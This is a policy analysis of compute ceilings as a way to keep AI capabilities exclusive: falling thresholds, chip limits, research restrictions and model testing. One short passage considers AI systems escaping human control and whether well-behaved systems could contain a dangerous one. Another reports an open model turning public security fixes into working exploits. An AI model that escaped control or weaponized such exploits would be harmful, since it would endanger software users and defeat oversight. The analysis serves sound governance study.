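A few attempts cost little. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, an attempt of up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average, and none cost more than $60. Each doubling of the token limit added about the same amount to the success rate, so large improvements get expensive quickly. A ceiling on training runs doesn't restrict these attempts, and even a cap on chips would probably allow a few long ones.

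### Staying ahead and keeping a capability exclusive

A government might want relative exclusion, which means keeping outsiders behind its program, or absolute exclusion, which means keeping them from a particular capability. Chess illustrates the difference. Fogelson and colleagues observe that any cheap smartphone can now beat the world champion, though more powerful chess programs can still improve. A limit on computing power could keep someone from having the best chess program for a very long time, but it would no longer keep them from beating every human.

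A fixed ceiling can maintain relative exclusion long after outsiders have passed the program's original level, as long as the program keeps training with more compute than the ceiling allows and improves its methods at least as fast as outsiders do. The lead matters most in direct competition. Pilz and colleagues give the examples of financial trading and court cases, where being slightly better than an opponent can bring most of the reward.

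However, a program may want to give up some of its lead. One argument for merging the laboratories is that they could take more time over safety. If outsiders keep improving and the program stops training better models for a year, it loses a year of its lead. A program two years ahead can't pause for three years and expect to stay ahead, unless the government also lowers the ceiling or slows outsiders some other way.

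The program's later progress mostly doesn't matter for absolute exclusion. Fogelson and colleagues conclude that limits on compute only delay access to capabilities that become dangerous at a fixed threshold, such as reliably guiding a novice through making a biological weapon. They add that some dangers also depend on scale, including how many targets an attacker can reach. A group with few chips might be able to attack one hospital but not hundreds at once, so a cap on chips could reduce the damage even after the group had a capable model.

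The same question arises for AI systems that people might fail to control. If one such system could cause a catastrophe by itself, safety depends on the most dangerous system anyone can build, and the program's lead offers little protection. But if well-behaved systems can contain a dangerous one, a program with better models and more copies of them could protect everyone else.

### Using the lead for defense

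In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz describe a "critical period" between a leader's discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to groups with fewer resources. The leader can use that time to build defenses, for example by having its best models find and fix software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. Even if weaker models become nearly as good, the leader can run many more copies to look for attacks.

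Pilz and colleagues suggest that governments might have to pay for defenses that protect everyone, because companies may have little reason to build them. Defensive systems may also need permission to act inside sensitive networks, which creates new risks, and protecting people from manipulation could require monitoring private messages.

The critical period for cyberattacks currently seems to last months. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap was 6 to 10 months for open models released in the first nine months of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a similar lag of 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3 in October.

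These lags may make defenders' position look worse than it is. CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, found GLM-5.2 still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. AISI also warns that its result doesn't predict how soon open models will match the large jumps that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April. Z.ai was not under an American compute ceiling or cut off from American research, and outsiders under both restrictions would probably take longer.

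But finding a flaw first is only part of defending against it. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were already public, but users had not yet received them. A central program could find thousands of flaws with a secret model and still put users at risk if it published the fixes faster than they could install them.

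Secrecy can also waste the critical period by delaying preparation. The organizations that would need to prepare include software companies, hospitals and firms that make DNA to order, and most of them would be outside the program. If the program kept a dangerous capability secret, they might not start preparing until outsiders were close to reproducing it. Heim and Pilz want leading developers to share such discoveries with governments early, but a government program would also have to decide how much to tell everyone else.

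Biology may be the hardest case. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very good protein model might not find a cure for a toxin designed with a somewhat weaker one. Better AI may then be less useful than controls on laboratory equipment and checks on synthetic DNA orders, which can stop someone from making a pathogen even if they know how. Heim and Pilz think governments should prepare ways, including tighter control over compute, to delay the spread of capabilities that strongly favor attackers.

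## Lowering the ceiling and other ways to make it last

A government that wants a compute ceiling to last longer can lower it, limit the chips outsiders hold, or slow the research that makes training more efficient. Or it can stop using compute to exclude people and rely on tests of finished models instead.

Slowing research could extend the wait the most. Reducing g from 10 to 3 roughly doubles the whole wait, and if efficiency stopped improving, the ceiling would hold indefinitely. Cutting the ceiling tenfold adds 2.1 years at g = 3, or one year at g = 10.

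### A ceiling that falls every year

To keep a capability out of reach, the ceiling eventually has to fall as fast as the compute that the capability requires. If it starts at L₀, then after t years it has to be at

L₀ / g^t.

At g = 3, a ceiling of 10^25 FLOP would drop ninefold in two years, to about 1.1 × 10^24. At g = 10, it would drop a hundredfold, to 10^23.

Lowering the ceiling from the first day preserves the gap, which is also the government's margin for error. With a hundredfold gap and g = 3, a fixed ceiling holds for about four years, so the government could wait before lowering it. But the margin would shrink during the wait, and the government would have to know when the gap had closed.

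A schedule written in advance can be wrong in either direction. Suppose the ceiling falls by a factor of s each year, and s is smaller than g. A gap of G then closes after

t = ln G / (ln g − ln s)

years. If officials plan for threefold yearly gains and the true rate is 10, a hundredfold gap closes in 3.8 years, compared with 2.0 under a fixed ceiling. If they plan for tenfold gains and the true rate is 3, outsiders go backward. After two years, their largest legal run has only about a tenth of the effective compute it had at the start, so they can't retrain models as good as the ones they already sell.

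Lowering the ceiling also doesn't remove models that already exist. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a draft treaty, led by the United States and China, to stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP would apply to further training of models that predate the treaty. By mid-2025, 50 to 100 models had already passed 10^24 FLOP. Many have open weights, so governments can't stop people from using them but may be able to stop people from substantially improving them.

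The treaty applies the same limits to everyone, so it has no privileged central program, but it faces the same technical problem. Scher and colleagues set the threshold at 10^24 FLOP, about a third of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3, partly to leave a buffer against better algorithms. A threefold buffer lasts one year at g = 3 and less than six months at g = 10.

### Who would change the number

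Article 51(3) of the AI Act requires the European Commission to update the Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP to account for better algorithms and more efficient hardware. The American law firm Fenwick & West quotes the provision in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*. The Commission changes the threshold through delegated acts, a kind of secondary law that the European Parliament or the member states can block.

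Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the Act contains no formula for adjusting its threshold automatically. Article 51(3) also doesn't specify whether the threshold should go up or down. Heim and Koessler see reasons for both. Regulators might lower a threshold as algorithms improve, because smaller runs then produce more capable models. They might raise it if they learn that the models it covers are fairly harmless, if it starts to burden small companies, or if society gets better at coping with attacks and failures. Ansari reports that Erben and colleagues, in a 2025 study of the Act, recommended raising the European figure to 10^26. That may be sensible for a rule that triggers paperwork, but a ceiling on compute has to be lowered.

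Treaty proposals differ in how quickly they would let anyone change the threshold. The draft by Miotti and Wasil would have governments meet at least once a year in Geneva to review it, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025). With yearly reviews and g = 10, a ceiling that was right at one meeting would be ten times too high by the next. Under the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose, the head of a technical body could change the thresholds immediately if waiting posed a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it.

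A domestic agency would not face a foreign veto, but it would have to impose losses on the same companies repeatedly. A developer that bought chips for a run of 10^25 FLOP would soon have far more chips than it could legally use for one run. Publishing the schedule years ahead would help developers plan, but it would commit the agency to its guess about g.

Another option is to write the limit in effective compute, for example as 10^25 FLOP with the methods of 2026. A developer with methods ten times as efficient could then use only a tenth as many operations, and nobody would need to amend the law. Heim and Koessler think effective compute tracks risk better than raw compute but is much harder to measure. Regulators would need either a reliable general figure for g, which doesn't exist, or tests of each developer's methods.

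### How many models a threshold catches

As training runs grow, more models exceed a fixed threshold each year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will have passed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 will have passed 10^26.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. Its conservative scenario gave 61 for 2030 and its aggressive scenario gave 528. The scenarios differ in how much companies invest, how many models they produce and how many of those models are near the frontier. These figures aren't directly comparable with Kumar and Manning's because Epoch AI counted only notable models and treated DeepSeek-V3 and R1, a further-trained version of V3, as one model.

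Both forecasts date from spring 2025. A separate list by Epoch AI, which ends in mid-2025, has 33 publicly disclosed models above 10^25 and another 22 that might be.

These forecasts indicate the regulator's workload under a rule that triggers duties, and roughly how much development a ceiling would prevent. A falling ceiling would soon affect many more developers than the forecasts suggest. At g = 10, a ceiling of 10^25 FLOP would fall to 10^23 after two years, and in May 2025 Epoch AI already knew of at least 324 models that had probably passed that level.

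Kumar and Manning also considered a threshold that moves with the frontier and covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest run. It would cover a median of 14 to 16 models a year, which would make the workload much steadier. But a moving ceiling would make old capabilities available sooner. Suppose outsiders may always use a hundredth of the compute in the largest run, and the compute in that run grows 5× a year. At g = 3, they would match the program's original model in 1.7 years instead of 4.2.

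### Where lowering ends

If a government keeps lowering the ceiling, it eventually has to police hardware that ordinary people own. The table shows when the ceiling would reach the amount of training that different machines can do in a year, if it starts at 10^25 FLOP and falls by a factor of g each year. It assumes the machines run at 40% of their top speed and a gaming card is a fifth as fast as an H100. The H100 prices are based on Scher and colleagues' figure of $500,000 for sixteen H100s in 2025.

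| Hardware | Rough price | FLOP in a year | Years at g = 3 | Years at g = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 H100s | $3 million | 1.3 × 10^24 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| 16 H100s | $500,000 | 2 × 10^23 | 3.6 | 1.7 |
| One H100 | $30,000 | 1.3 × 10^22 | 6.1 | 2.9 |
| One gaming card | Under $2,500 | 2.5 × 10^21 | 7.5 | 3.6 |

A university or a small company could own any of the first three, and a household could own the last. The times would be shorter if owners trained for more than a year or bought faster cards as they came out, and longer if efficiency improved more slowly in small runs, which seems plausible.

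Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and think doing so would be morally undesirable even if it were possible. Lowering the ceiling can therefore make compute limits last several years longer if g is around 3, but adds much less time if g is around 10.

### Limiting and tracking chips

A limit on chips reduces the compute outsiders have and makes a ceiling on training runs easier to enforce. The draft treaty gives governments 120 days to find every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s and put it in a monitored facility. Owners keep their chips and can use them remotely to run existing models, while inspectors check that nobody uses them for banned training.

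Scher and colleagues set the limit at 16 chips for practical reasons. Using low-precision arithmetic at half its top speed, a cluster of that size takes about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring begins, and two years to reach the banned level of 10^24. Few individuals own that many chips. A lower limit would also be harder to enforce. Data centers with 100,000 chips are easy to find, and those with 10,000 probably are too. Scher and colleagues are unsure about sites with 1,000, and think clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find.

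As algorithms improve, the limit has to fall toward the cluster sizes that are hardest to find. At g = 3, a limit of 16 chips would have to fall to about five chips after one year and fewer than two chips after two years. Scher and colleagues accept that the limit might have to drop to eight chips, but halving it would gain only about eight months.

New chips are easier to track than those already sold. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest features on those processors. Peter Barnett argues in *The Closing Window* that governments should try to keep the industry this concentrated, partly through export controls on chipmaking equipment. He also suggests limiting small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips and encouraging them to rent computing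 power from large data centers.

This would suit a central program well, because a few cloud companies could count nearly all the operations that outsiders used. It would also make every university and start-up dependent on those companies and on whoever regulated them. Barnett presents these as cheap preparations that keep a later halt possible, and they cost much less than confiscating chips. But his proposals don't assume a central program, and a government that controlled both the leading AI program and everyone else's access to chips would have a great deal of power.

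Chips could eventually count their own operations and report them. Ansari cites an estimate that this would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. If efficiency improved 3× a year over those five and a half to eight years, the compute needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of about 400 to 6,600. Until such chips are widespread, governments would need inspectors, cameras and physical access. According to Ansari, the EU, the UK and the United States all lack an independent technical way to check the compute figures that developers report.

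Domestic chip limits don't bind foreign developers. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* was more hopeful in November 2024, suggesting that strong export controls and very good security for model weights might let the United States rely on domestic rules for a while. Open Chinese models have since come within months of the frontier, so a purely American ceiling now looks much less useful for keeping a capability exclusive.

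### Restricting research on efficiency

Restrictions on research would reduce g itself. Scher and colleagues call such restrictions controversial and normally a bad idea, but think the treaty they propose would fail without them. One reason is that steady yearly gains in efficiency would eventually make consumer computers dangerous. They also worry that sudden advances on the scale of the Transformer might come with little warning. Finally, a completely different approach to AI might need so little compute that the limits on training would hardly matter.

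The treaty would restrict research on four things:

- better training methods for general-purpose AI
- training spread across many sites
- the manufacture of AI chips
- more efficient chip designs

An international body would decide which of this work governments must monitor and which they must ban. Governments would also have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing banned research. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal. Monitored training runs could use only methods on an approved list, so an unfamiliar method would be a sign that someone had done banned research.

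Most of the checking would involve people. Inspectors from the United States and China would interview researchers, track where they work and be based in high-risk organizations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions have some technical knowledge of AI.

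Watching a few hundred people seems feasible but might not be enough. Barnett's earlier catalog of innovations showed that researchers developed many important methods with only a handful of chips, so monitoring data centers would miss much of this work. Scher and colleagues admit that small projects on unconventional kinds of AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary hardware.

The ban would also be hard to keep narrow. The treaty's definition of AI methods includes selecting and generating training data, and better data may explain much of the recent progress. A company that builds a cleaner collection of medical texts might be working on a permitted application, but the same techniques could improve a general model. Officials would have to decide which it was doing, and they would probably face thousands of such cases.

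Precedents for controlling research are mixed. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone creates it, even outside government. In 1979, the US government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works. It then dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never ruled on whether such secrecy violates the right to free speech. Until 1996, the United States controlled encryption as a military technology, but strong encryption software still spread around the world. A center founded in 1994 took a gentler approach, giving former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work. Scher and colleagues say that precedents show such measures are possible but don't show that they will work.

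Banning only publication would be less intrusive. Outsiders could keep doing research, but each would have to rediscover what the others had found. This could slow them considerably, because most of the methods Barnett traced in DeepSeek-V3 came from outside DeepSeek. But the ban would also hide outsiders' progress from the government, making it harder to know how far to lower the ceiling.

*The Closing Window* concludes that governments would probably need some research restrictions if they wanted to restrain AI for more than a few months. It also explains that the restrictions could fail if researchers moved to countries that refuse to cooperate, or if governments did not let foreign inspectors into classified programs. Barnett considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, so a ban would have to come before the discoveries it was meant to prevent.

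A central program would find such restrictions harder to justify than a treaty's members would, because it would ban outsiders from research that it continued itself, whereas a treaty would require everyone to stop. The best outside researchers would have a strong reason to move abroad, and the program would no longer benefit from reading their work.

Barnett points out that restrictions on human researchers become far less effective once AI systems can do the research. Interviewing a few thousand people reveals little if a model on a small private cluster is designing and running the experiments. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that existing models did not obviously seem capable enough for this to matter much. AI systems now do part of the work at leading laboratories, so that judgment is out of date. To restrict research done by AI, a government might have to monitor what people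 use finished models for, which is much more intrusive than monitoring training.

### Testing models instead of banning large runs

Heim and Koessler would use compute only as a first filter, followed by tests of the model itself. They would still allow precautionary rules based on compute alone if regulators could lift the rules once tests showed they were unnecessary. An outsider could then train a very large model as long as it lacked the dangerous capability.

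A rule based on capability doesn't weaken as algorithms improve, because a model that can help someone design a pathogen fails the test however little compute it took to train. But the compute filter that determines which models are tested does weaken. If a capability now takes 3 × 10^25 FLOP and regulators test every model above 10^25, then at g = 3 models with that capability will start to fall below the filter after a year. Regulators would have to keep lowering the filter, but developers newly above it would face a round of tests rather than a ban.

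Tests also take effect later than a compute ceiling. Scher and colleagues would rather limit capabilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it. By the time a model fails a test, its developer already has the capability the limit was meant to prevent. *The Closing Window* adds that a developer can't prove it has deleted every copy of a model.

Some critics think compute isn't a good filter. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing too fast for a fixed threshold. She adds that lawmakers never justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26, and that researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale. One of her examples is Meta's Llama 3 8B, which easily outperforms Falcon 180B with less than a twentieth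 of its parameters. But developers can train a small model on far more text, so parameter count is a poor guide to training compute, and the example is weaker evidence than it looks.

Hooker recommends a threshold that adjusts automatically to cover a set percentage of each year's models, based on an index of several measures. *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy paper from Cohere, the AI company whose research lab she then led, also suggests thresholds that adjust over time. A percentile rule would keep a regulator's workload manageable, but it would do little to keep a capability exclusive. If every model improved, those below the threshold would be more capable than before and still escape scrutiny.

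Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker misjudges what compute thresholds are for and misdescribes the laws that use them. They agree that compute is a crude measure of risk, but argue that regulators can determine it early and cheaply, unlike the better measures.

Dean Ball objects on economic grounds in *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, a 2024 post in his newsletter Hyperdimensional. Banks generally want to grow even when larger banks face stricter rules, but AI companies want to use less compute for the same result even without a legal reason to. If policymakers keep raising the threshold to follow the frontier, he thinks, smaller developers will soon reach the same capabilities without any oversight, but if they leave it alone, it will eventually cover much of the industry. He would rather adapt existing laws and develop standards for testing models. Ball doesn't consider lowering the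 threshold, which would make it cover much of the industry even sooner.

*Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, published by the news site Transformer, defends thresholds mainly on the grounds that without them, regulators would have to require expensive safety tests for every new model. Large companies could afford the tests, but many start-ups could not, and most of the models tested would almost certainly pose no serious danger. A threshold that rises slowly would confine the burden to a handful of the largest developers.

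This is a good argument for using compute to decide whom to test. It doesn't support a compute ceiling, which targets the developers that the Transformer article proposes to spare. The article deliberately leaves open whether thresholds should rise or fall in the long run. A government trying to keep a capability exclusive has to keep lowering them, and each cut affects smaller developers than the last.
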